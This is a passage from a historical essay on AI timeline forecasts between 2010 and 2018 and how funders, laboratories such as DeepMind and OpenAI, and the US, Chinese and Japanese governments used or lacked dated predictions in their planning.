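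The 20-year scenario had a more direct role in the grant to MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers and eight outside academics to review MIRI's mathematical research. The advisers agreed that this work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. They also judged that a bright graduate student working without supervision might produce about the same results in one to three years. The funder gave $500,000 and decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It is impossible to tell how much the timeline affected that decision, because slow progress would have been a reason for caution anyway. In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years.

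Open Philanthropy's largest early grant was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, in March 2017. The $10 million a year was nearly as much as Open Philanthropy had recommended for AI risk in all of 2016. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) argues that AI risk would be "disproportionately important" if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that OpenAI would in that case probably have far more influence than groups working only on safety. Karnofsky was to join OpenAI's board as part of the deal.

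The same page says that it is very hard to predict or plan for anything ten or more years away. The funder still used its forecast to decide that an early arrival deserved attention. It then looked for a position from which it could respond to many different futures, and did not try to work out what OpenAI should be doing in 2030.

The grant also shows why it mattered that the forecast depended on a few friends. Amodei and Paul Christiano, another adviser, now worked at OpenAI, the organisation that received the most money. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and none of it shows that the forecast was wrong. But an outsider who wanted to know whether the funder had overestimated the chance of early AI had to rely on people with close personal ties to the decision.

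### Ord on when to do which work

A funder that accepts the 10% estimate still has to decide how to divide its effort between preparing for an early arrival and preparing for a later one. Two researchers at FHI had already worked on this problem.

In a 2014 essay, Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) does the most good. One reason to wait is that people are "nearsighted" about distant threats and can see what would help more clearly as a threat gets closer. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may later find that it was the wrong kind, or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

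Other considerations favour doing some kinds of work early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by correcting its course sooner. Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later, until the movement runs out of people who are easy to persuade. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last effect.

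He concluded that the next decade should be spent mainly on planning, training and growth, with most research on specific risks coming later. He thought it plausible that doing this research immediately was less than a tenth as valuable as doing it later, while an hour spent on growth immediately might be worth ten times as much as one spent later.

Ord based the argument on the 50% dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, from which he inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But AI is as likely to come before a 50% date as after it, and the survey's 10% dates were only about a decade away. Research saved for the 2030s would be too late if AI came that early. In a postscript, Ord credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with pointing out a strong reason to do some research early as a hedge.

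### Cotton-Barratt's case for the early scenario

Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned that reason into a model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with safety work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years. Many people will be able to work on the later problem, but only people working now can help with the early one.

The model assumes that nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Suppose a problem is as likely to need between 10 and 100 person-years of work as between 100 and 1,000. Going from 10 to 100 then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as much work. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total work, *x*, and one more person-year adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. To get the value of that person-year,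 multiply by the probability *p* that the scenario happens at all:

value of the next person-year ∝ *p* ÷ *x*

Suppose, for example, that an early arrival has a 10% probability, with 10 person-years of safety work expected before it, and a late arrival has a 90% probability, with 1,000 person-years expected before it. The next person-year is worth 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 for the early case and 0.9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0009 for the late one. It is therefore worth about eleven times as much when spent on the early case, even though that case is nine times less likely.

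The early case's advantage shrinks as more work goes into it. The two values are equal once the early case has about 111 person-years, so a funder using these numbers would put roughly the next 100 person-years into the early case and then start to divide its effort. The early case would also have the advantage at any probability above about 1%, though this threshold depends on how much work is expected. By coincidence, 1% is also the minimum probability Karnofsky was highly confident about.

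Cotton-Barratt's own calculation corrected for nearsightedness, since people can better judge what would help with a nearby problem. He collected estimates from colleagues at FHI, whose median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one.

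Only five to eight people answered each question, and their answers varied widely. Combining the lowest estimate of each quantity gives a ratio of about 0.12, which strongly favours the later problem, and combining the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt took the result as a sign that planners might be neglecting early scenarios, not as a precise guide. He also suspected a social reason for the neglect. If early AI has a 1% chance, the people who prepared for it will look foolish in most of the other 99% of cases, so it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing.

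### Assumptions that would reverse the result

The result depends most on how quickly extra work loses its value. The table applies three assumptions to the example above. Values can be compared only within a row, because the units differ between rows.

| How the value of extra work falls | Next person-year, early case | Next person-year, late case |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to 1/*x* (logarithmic returns) | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
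| In proportion to 1/√*x* (square-root returns) | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Not at all (constant returns) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two cases are almost tied with square-root returns, but with constant returns only the probabilities matter, and they favor the late case nine to one. The early case can also lose if safety requires some minimum amount of work. If that minimum were 200 person-years, for example, an eleventh person-year would achieve nothing unless many more followed it.

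The estimate of 10 person-years could also be too low. If signs of an early arrival led governments and companies to assign many more people to safety research, the total might reach several hundred person-years in time, and the late case would again come out ahead. But late recruits might each contribute less than early ones if the research has to be done in sequence.

Growth can reverse the result even with logarithmic returns. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so that adding 1% to the work done so far on a problem raises the total by 1% at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% raises the chance of success by the same amount whether the total is 10 person-years or 1,000. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, rather than on its future total. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later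 problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later problem was then worth about one and a half times as much as work on the early one. He considered both models extreme and expected the truth to lie between them.

Open Philanthropy did not justify its grants with a calculation like this one, but the reasons it gave fit both models. It supported a Berkeley centre for five years to train and attract researchers, which makes most sense if early work leads to more work later. In arguing for the OpenAI grant, it gave special weight to the possibility that advanced AI would arrive within 20 years, when fewer people would have had time to prepare.

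## What AI laboratories said in public and planned on in private, 2010–2018

Open Philanthropy had already published a forecast when it gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, but OpenAI had not. Four months later, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, sent two co-founders a plan under which AGI might arrive in as little as six to eight years. The plan became public only after one of the recipients, Elon Musk, sued the company. A founder of DeepMind, the rival that worried OpenAI most, had posted his forecast dates on a blog before DeepMind existed.

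### Legg's forecasts and DeepMind's twenty-year plan

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He reviewed his predictions every year on his personal blog. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that for ten years he had expected roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to attach probabilities, his most likely year was still 2025, his mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

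Like Moravec and Kurzweil, Legg began with hardware. He extended a chart of the fastest supercomputers to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, and concluded that computing power would probably stop being the obstacle. The date then depended on finding the right algorithms, and he relied on neuroscience to estimate when that would happen. Leading experts had told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. The cortex was much harder, and he doubted that neuroscientists would help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine-learning researchers would build something to fill its role within ten years.

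In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% confident in such a narrow window when people with similar expertise, such as the MIT cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed the same research gave roughly similar dates, and admitted that this was quite likely selection bias.

At the end of 2011 Legg kept the forecast and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its peak was at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Counting from the end of 2011, the peak is 13 years away and the mean 16, which is enough to work out a 50% date of about 2027 and a 90% date of about 2036. But when Alexander Kruel asked him for dates at around the same time, Legg gave 2018 for 10%, 2028 for 50% and 2050 for 90%. The 50% dates nearly match, but his 90% date is 14 years later than the curve's, so he was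 much less sure how late it might arrive than the published curve implied.

Few planners would have come across these forecasts. Legg ended a talk in London in October 2009 with a scenario for the early 2020s, to an audience of 50 people, according to Wood's *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009).

Hassabis gave the best-known account of DeepMind's own planning in 2024, when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the founders had thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, and that it was on track. That timeline runs to 2030, close to Legg's mean, so the recollection fits what one founder was writing at the time. But Hassabis was speaking many years later, and people tend to remember a plan as firmer than it was once it seems to be working.

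Hassabis sounded less hurried in public. In early 2015, when DeepMind presented a program that had learned to play Atari games, he told reporters that any technology people needed to worry about was decades away. He may have believed this and still been aiming for 2030, since a project can overrun and human-level AI need not be dangerous at once. But an official who heard only the 2015 remark would have been unlikely to guess the company's target.

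### Researchers who would not give a date

Legg also wrote in the comments that most of the AGI researchers he knew never mentioned AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank". If he was right, published forecasts were scarce partly because some researchers kept their expectations to themselves.

Others doubted that anyone could usefully predict AI's future. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who worked part-time at Google, compared the future to fog in a 2014 question-and-answer session on Reddit, saying he could see the next few years fairly clearly but nothing beyond about five. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody had landed there yet, so he saw no way to work on the problem productively. The roboticist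 Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years. He thought people were mistaking real advances in one part of AI for progress on the far larger problem of building a machine with its own intentions.

These positions have different consequences for a planner. Someone who cannot see past five years cannot rule out AGI in ten, so Hinton's fog analogy supports a very wide range of timelines. Brooks made a confident long-range forecast. Ng gave no year, but his comparison works only if advanced AI is so remote, or so unlike present systems, that early safety research would be wasted. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers disagreed with him on that point.

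### OpenAI's launch

OpenAI announced its founding as a non-profit in December 2015 and gave no date for human-level AI. "Because of AI's surprising history," it wrote, "it's hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach" (OpenAI, 2015). The surprises were that mastering chess had not led to general intelligence and that deep learning had suddenly begun to work on many different problems. The founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of their donors' $1 billion in the next few years.

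The founders' emails from that year give no date for AGI, but they often mention Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a message from May 2015 in which Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent in 2015. His memory is reliable on this point, because he had told the new staff on launch day that far larger organisations outgunned them.

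Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a much bigger number so that they would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. The resulting $1 billion figure was not based on an estimate of what AGI would cost. OpenAI says the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

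Musk was the first of them to estimate a rival's chances in the released emails. In February 2016 he wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind" might not pass 50% in two to three years but would likely pass 10%. He did not define the term, and he may have meant either the chance of it happening by 2019 or the chance, as judged in 2019, of it ever happening. Sutskever replied more cautiously that researchers still lacked key ideas, that it was unclear whether computers were fast enough, and that talented people mattered more than large computer clusters.

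### Sutskever's plan of July 2017

Seventeen months later, in June 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind about how much hardware AI research needed. OpenAI was training a program to play the video game Dota 2 and kept needing more computers. He explained to Musk that a big cluster used to let a laboratory run many experiments at once but not a single large one quickly, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, and the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

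The following month he set out a plan for reaching AGI. It is in the emails that OpenAI (2024) published while defending itself against Musk, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neural networks had been the right idea all along and had only lacked fast enough hardware.
2. Breakthroughs come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose the thread of anything slower. Hardware therefore limits what they can discover.
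3. Deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four to five years.
4. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment would use enough computing to produce AGI if somebody had the right algorithm.
5. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments at that scale.

Together these steps put the earliest arrival between 2023 and 2025. The third step is a growth rate of 10,000-fold in four years. In 2015 Grace had assumed that computing would become ten times cheaper over the same period. Both could have been right, because her figure was for the price of ordinary computing and his was for the speed of specialised chips. But a planner who knew only hers would have had little idea of the experiments OpenAI expected to run.

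The fifth step is the weakest. Sutskever listed several missing ideas, such as how a system could use one skill to learn another or cope with unfamiliar situations. He expected solutions because researchers with enough hardware had found them before, but he gave no probabilities.

OpenAI's short-range predictions from the same months are some guide to how far to trust its long-range one. In June 2017 Sutskever expected OpenAI's program to master one-on-one Dota 2 in a month, but it took two months to beat the best players. In July he expected a physical robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube by September, but Altman was still promising that demonstration in December 2018. Sutskever also wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017. Researchers were still struggling with them years later. All three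 predicted dates were too early, though Sutskever was writing to the laboratory's main donor and may have sounded more optimistic than he was.

Brockman used a date for the same purpose in January 2018. He told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years, and that those people were willing to donate and even more willing to invest. This is good evidence of what potential backers heard. *The OpenAI Mission*, an undated essay Brockman wrote for the public, is vaguer and describes AGI as something that might come "on a timescale relevant to my lifetime". Brockman was born in the late 1980s, so that could mean the 2070s.

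### Effects on hiring, computing and legal structure

The sums under discussion grew quickly once the founders had decided that computing was the limit.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015 | $100 million | Altman and Brockman's original fundraising plan |
| September 2016 | $10 million | Proposed price of three years of Microsoft computing listed at $60 million |
| July 2017 | Under $10 billion | All the hardware needed to build AGI, in Sutskever's estimate |
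| August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion | First funding round for a proposed for-profit company |
| December 2018 | Billions a year | The least that Musk thought would let OpenAI compete with Google |

The link between expectation and decision is clearest in computing. In his plan, Sutskever asked for an increase from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million a year to run them. Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had spent about $30 million on computing in 2017 and would spend about $50 billion in 2026, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). The 2026 figure is five times what Sutskever thought all the hardware for AGI would cost, though the comparison is a little unfair to him because much of the 2026 spending serves customers.

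OpenAI's hiring depended more on competition from rivals than on when AGI was expected. In early 2016 OpenAI was offering new researchers a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, while Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding members about $1.25 million a year. When Brockman asked whether to raise the offers, Musk told him to go higher or DeepMind would beat them. Later staffing plans were based on views about how AGI would be reached. Sutskever wanted 200 people by January 2020 because he thought progress now depended on how many clever people were trying out ideas. Six months later Brockman wanted 300 by the end of 2019 and 900 a year after that.

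By OpenAI's account, staff began calculating in early 2017 how much computing AGI might need and concluded that it would take billions of dollars a year, more than donations could cover. Emails from that summer support this. Brockman and Sutskever expected a data centre alone to cost $100 million, and Brockman proposed that OpenAI move from a non-profit to a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018. He was replying to Musk, who had forwarded a news story about China's plan, published that month, to lead the world in AI by 2030. Musk called it perhaps another reason to change course.

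But the founders had other motives too. Field recounts in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that Musk was already wondering in December 2016 whether the non-profit form had been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving fast and his own staff lacked urgency. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in September 2017 that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions. The talks then collapsed over whether Musk would control the company. The expected cost of AGI, more than its date, also made investors necessary, since a laboratory that expected to need billions of dollars over twenty years would have faced much the same problem.

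OpenAI still had some prospect of raising more from donors. According to second-hand notes by Musk's associate Shivon Zilis, Altman said that Karnofsky disliked the for-profit plan and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. A figure of $100 million was mentioned but not promised.

Musk left the board in February 2018. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam testified at the trial that Musk had told staff he was unhappy with their progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster. This is consistent with a November 2018 email in which Musk wrote that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to find the resources to match Google and would try to do so through Tesla instead.

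Altman eventually settled on a company whose investors could earn only a limited return. An early version, in March 2018, capped returns at 50 times the investment. The draft terms from that August show the expectation of AGI most plainly. They advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

Both sides in the lawsuit chose which documents to use, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in emails showing that AGI would need billions of dollars. Other messages might give a different impression of how seriously the founders took their predicted dates. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal, but the jurors were deciding legal claims, not what anyone had expected in 2017.

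### *AI and Compute*

In May 2018 OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its interest in hardware. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, measured the computing power used to train each of the largest AI systems since 2012. Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy on its forecast.

Where a paper gave enough detail, they counted the arithmetic operations in the training run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, assuming the chips had done useful work about a third of the time. They reported the results in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or nearly 10²⁰ operations.

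The total computing used to train the largest AI systems rose more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or one every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the usual version of Moore's law, it would have grown about sixfold.

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of more than tenfold a year, close to the rate in Sutskever's email. But he had been predicting faster hardware, and Amodei and Hernandez found that better chips explained only part of the increase. Most of it came from researchers paying to use more chips at once. Spending cannot grow tenfold a year for long, so the trend was less likely to last than one based on hardware alone. Amodei and Hernandez thought it could still continue for several years and that people should prepare for much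 more capable systems. They gave no date for any capability, and their chart could not be used to estimate one, because it measured the computing used to train AI systems rather than what those systems could do.

Nobody could have charted the growth in computing used to train neural networks much before the middle of the decade. Researchers seldom trained them on graphics chips before 2012, and a trend needs several years of data. Few papers stated how much computing the training had used, so somebody had to reconstruct each figure. People who studied hardware, such as Grace, tracked its price, which could not show that laboratories were buying far more of it.

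By early 2017, though, most of the systems on the chart already existed, and OpenAI was doing its private calculations more than a year before it published the chart. Sutskever's plan called for an "overwhelming hardware advantage", which would have given OpenAI a motive for keeping quiet, but none of the released emails mentions holding a chart back. The officials who wrote the White House reports of 2016 did not have the chart.

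## How governments planned for AI, 2015–2017

The American, Chinese and Japanese governments were planning for AI in public while OpenAI's founders were privately estimating when AGI might arrive. The governments had much less inside information. American officials proposed watching for signs that general AI was getting closer. Chinese officials set goals with target dates for their country's AI industry. The Japanese government already surveyed thousands of experts about every five years on when they expected new technologies to arrive.

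### The White House on general AI

In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council defined general AI as a future system that seems at least as intelligent as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It saw "a broad chasm" between this and current AI, which could handle only particular jobs such as translating text or recognising images. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In a footnote, though, the Council gave the range of expert opinion as 2030, then only 14 years away, to centuries in the future.

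Officials had heard similar views from the public. In June, the White House had asked for comments on AI and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprints extracts from those that dealt with long-term questions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society of AI researchers, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery thought it was decades away and might never come. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, called general AI unlikely in the near term. None of the three extracts gives a year or a probability.

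The Council cited one survey with numerical forecasts, by Müller and Bostrom, and reported that half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. In the same survey, the 100 most-cited researchers were closer to the mainstream experts whose consensus the Council was describing, and their median date for a 50% chance of general AI was 2050.

Quoting the most-cited researchers' 50% date of 2050 would have suited the Council's argument better, but neither that date nor the one it quoted fits its claim that broad human-level AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years. If the probability rises evenly from 10% in 2024 to 50% in 2050, it reaches about 28% by 2036. The same calculation for all respondents gives about 41%. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that could do most professions, which is easier than the full range of cognitive tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the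 whole difference between the survey results and the Council's claim.

The Council set aside the survey's early dates for general AI, calling the predictions "highly uncertain" and citing the finding that forecasts beyond ten years were rarely better than coin flips. But the same objection applied to its own forecast, made 20 years ahead, that general AI would not arrive before 2036. If nobody can forecast that far, officials had no more reason to be confident that general AI would not arrive by then than that it would.

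The Council also argued that long-term fears should hardly affect current policy, because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with smaller risks that were already visible, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on more advanced AI and how to manage it. An agency that learns how to test self-driving cars, for example, could later apply those skills to more capable systems. This is a good argument for building expertise, but it is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on long-term safety research or how soon the results are needed, because both depend on when general AI might arrive.

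President Obama expressed much the same view in an interview with *Wired*, which MIRI quotes. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over "three decades, five decades", he said, later generations could work out what to do.

### Milestones as a substitute for dates

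At its workshops and meetings, the Council asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. They tended to give three answers:

- **Broader tasks.** AI systems would gradually take on wider and less structured work. One milestone would be a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- **Fewer methods.** AI relied on separate methods for different uses, and researchers would gradually unify them. A milestone would be a single method that worked where people had previously needed several.
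- **Solutions to particular technical problems.** Researchers most often named transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another. A program trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian, much faster than if it had started from nothing.

Milestones are easier to check than a forecast for 2040, but not all of these examples would be good warnings. The Council defined general AI by its cognitive abilities, and a machine might have all of them before anyone built a robot hand that could clean a bathroom. Officials waiting for the cleaning robot could then miss general AI. Transfer learning would be hard to use as a warning because it can improve gradually and may have no clear arrival date.

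A milestone also has to come early enough for the government to act on it. If building up a field of safety research takes ten years, a milestone that accurately signals general AI five years ahead still comes five years too late. To judge whether a milestone will come early enough, officials have to estimate how long general AI will take once researchers reach it, which is also a forecast. Obama's benchmarks would give later generations time only if they appeared decades before general AI. The Council did not estimate the time from any of its milestones to general AI, or attach any action to them.

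Three of its recommendations dealt with monitoring. Recommendation 10 was for its own subcommittee on machine learning and AI to follow developments and report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones. The subcommittee would update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed and consider reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to monitor AI in other countries. Recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed of their progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon".

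None of the three provided for new forecasts. The Council had said that repeated expert surveys were useful, particularly if they were frequent enough to show changes of opinion, and had suggested forecasting tournaments, such as prediction markets, to get frequent estimates. It had also noted that analysts could often predict technical developments from trends in papers and patents. But it did not recommend funding any of this.

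Recommendation 12 was the most likely to produce a date. Sutskever's plan for reaching AGI, written nine months later, contained the kind of information officials wanted from industry, but the recommendation did not require companies to share it. The Council itself had warned that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor.

### What happened after January 2017

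It is unclear whether the subcommittee produced regular reports on milestones after Donald Trump became president in January 2017. MITRE (2018), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, observed that the White House science office had continued the Council's work on AI and raised it to a higher level within the Council. The Council now had a Select Committee on AI, and the government's unclassified spending on AI research had grown by more than 40% since 2015, to just over $1.5 billion.

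This is evidence that officials were still interested in AI, but a committee can coordinate research without asking how close general AI is. MITRE was urging the Select Committee to set specific outcomes for federal research and track progress on each. If officials were not yet tracking their own research programme in this way, they probably were not systematically tracking milestones elsewhere.

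Government planners would have needed a lot of help from companies. US venture capitalists put an estimated $6 billion into AI in 2017, about four times what the government was spending. That estimate excludes research inside large technology firms. MITRE described the government as "neither the intellectual leader nor predominant sponsor" of AI research, so the government's usual ways of getting researchers to cooperate would not work well. Many leading figures in the field were also reluctant to see the government use AI.

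### Plans and pictures without dated forecasts

Alongside its report, the Council published a plan for federal AI research. The plan had seven strategies but no dates. The strategies included studying the ethical and social effects of AI, making systems safe and secure, sharing data, and developing standards and benchmarks. The plan did not assign research to particular agencies. Agencies would keep to their own missions and budgets while coordinating with one another.

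MITRE thought the seven strategies were technically sound but that the freedom the plan gave agencies had limited its effect. It wanted a lead agency for each outcome and budget officials to check that agencies were funding their share. A list of research areas remains sensible whether AI advances quickly or slowly, but for the same reason it gives an agency little help in deciding what to do first.

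Stanford's September 2016 report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", described how AI might change eight areas of life in a typical North American city by 2030, including transport, health care, education and public safety. The panel did not try to predict when general AI would be developed. Its members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni, who had both argued publicly that there was no need to worry yet about dangerous AI.

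A city official could use descriptions like these to think about parking or hospital staffing. They were less useful for judging how likely the overall forecast was, because the panel mostly gave its expectations without probabilities. Stanford intended to repeat the exercise for a hundred years, so later readers could at least see how expert expectations had changed.

### China's targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030

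China's State Council released its plan on 20 July 2017, nine months after the White House report. In DigiChina's translation, the plan has goals for three dates, each with a minimum size for the core AI industry and for related industries.

| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technology | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion RMB | 1 trillion RMB | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
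| 2025 | 400 billion RMB | 5 trillion RMB | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies leading the world | First AI laws, and the ability to assess and control AI safety |
| 2030 | 1 trillion RMB | 10 trillion RMB | Lead the world in theory, technology and applications | More complete laws, ethical norms and policies |

The State Council did not estimate how likely China was to meet these targets. If the industry fell short in 2020, officials could spend more or change their policies, whereas a forecaster who was wrong about 2020 would have reason to change her expectations for 2025 and 2030.

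The figures still suggest how officials imagined AI would develop. To meet the targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. This growth is fast but very steady, as one might expect of a useful technology spreading from one industry to the next. The targets include no jump in growth from machines becoming able to do most human work, and none of the dated goals mentions human-level AI.

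The State Council expected large changes from AI. It wanted AI to become "the main driving force" of China's industrial upgrading by 2025, and it listed possible harms to jobs, privacy, social stability and international relations. It said China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and was strong in speech and image recognition, but lacked major original work in basic theory, the best chips and enough leading researchers.

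Many of the goals compare China with other countries, so whether China meets them does not depend much on what AI can do. If research stalled everywhere in 2018, China could still have the world's best AI in 2030. If American companies built general AI in 2028, China might have an industry worth more than a trillion RMB and still be behind in the most important technology. The State Council's choice of 2030 therefore implicitly assumed that leading by then would be soon enough to matter.

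The State Council's plan set goals for the technology that are hard to check. For example, it called for AI that can learn autonomously to achieve breakthroughs in many areas by 2025, but arguably it had already done so when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The plan was more specific about the obstacles, naming unsupervised learning and comprehensive reasoning as difficult problems that researchers should concentrate on. The Chinese government treated these problems as work to fund, whereas Karnofsky had used a similar list to estimate a probability.

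The plan went further than the American one by setting a date for safety rules. Under it, the country expected to be able to assess and control AI by 2025, close to 2024, the year by which the most-cited researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving. There is no sign that officials chose 2025 because of that forecast, and it is also the middle of the plan's three round-numbered years.

### How Japan asked experts for dates

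Japan was already doing roughly what the White House had only described as useful. Its government started a national survey of future technology in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research institute, has run the survey since the fifth edition in 1992, and it uses the Delphi method with two rounds of questions.

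In 2014, committees in eight fields drew up 932 topics for the tenth survey, each describing a technology or social change that might matter between 2016 and 2050. AI was one of 12 subfields in information technology. In September, 4,309 experts answered the online questionnaire. They chose the subfields they knew, and about half answered questions in only one. The average topic had 64 respondents.

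Respondents rated each topic's importance and uncertainty, and Japan's competitiveness in that area. They then estimated when it would be technically possible somewhere in the world and when it would be in use in Japan. For each estimate, they could pick a year up to 2050 or say that it had already happened, that it would not happen, or that they did not know. NISTEP reported the median of the years people picked.

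Four of the topics that respondents found most uncertain concern AI or related research. The percentages are for people who thought the topic had happened or would happen.

| Topic | Technically possible | In use in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A system with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that processes information as well as a human brain | 2024 (56%) | 2030 (41%) |
| A theory of how the brain processes information, and of the limits of its abilities | 2025 (50%) | 2032 (36%) |
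| Systems for education and generating ideas that make use of creative people's unspoken knowledge | 2025 (62%) | 2030 (60%) |
| A robot that starts with a small child's perception and learning ability and, with human teaching, acquires an adult's working skills | 2030 (56%) | 2037 (48%) |

NISTEP's dates of 2024 for a human-like brain and 2030 for a robot with adult skills are much earlier than 2050, the year by which the most-cited researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance. Much of the difference comes from NISTEP's method. It counted something as technically possible once a laboratory could see how to develop it, which may be long before anyone has a working product. The median also leaves out respondents who did not name a year. Only 56% of respondents thought the brain-like system had been or would be achieved, so just over a quarter of all respondents expected it by 2024.

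These answers are also difficult to turn into a timeline because each expert gave one year and no probabilities. NISTEP reported the range containing the middle half of the answers, but that range measures how much the experts disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was. If every expert had thought there was a 10% chance of a learning robot by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2030, they might all have answered 2030, and planners would not have known about the 10% chance by 2020.

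### Round numbers and second thoughts

Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, compared the first round of answers with a second round held in October 2014. Their figures suggest that respondents used round numbers. Of the 931 topics with dates for both questions, 65% had a first-round median for technical possibility of exactly 2020 (245 topics) or exactly 2025 (362 topics).

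The survey's horizon was 2050, but the experts placed most technologies within the next decade or so. Only 66 topics, or 7%, had a technical date after 2025, and the learning robot was one of them.

For the tenth survey, NISTEP used the first-round answers as its main results and kept the second round for comparison. Organisers of earlier surveys had instead tried to bring experts towards agreement. Yokoo and Koshiba explain the drawback of seeking agreement with an example from 1986. A few months before high-temperature superconductors were discovered, some experts in a survey had written that these materials might arrive early, but the published result reflected the majority view and omitted theirs.

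When people answered again, the median date moved for about 20% of topics, typically to two or three years later. The range containing the middle half of the answers narrowed for around half of the topics. Early and late answers both moved towards the middle, and most people who had named years after 2030 and changed their minds chose dates at least five years earlier.

For most technologies, a difference of a couple of years would matter little to a government. The narrower range in the second round is more worrying, because planners could mistake it for greater certainty when some respondents had simply moved their answers closer to the group's. Only 45% of the first-round respondents took part again, compared with over 80% in earlier surveys, so some of the differences between the two rounds may also come from who returned.

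### How the survey fed into science plans

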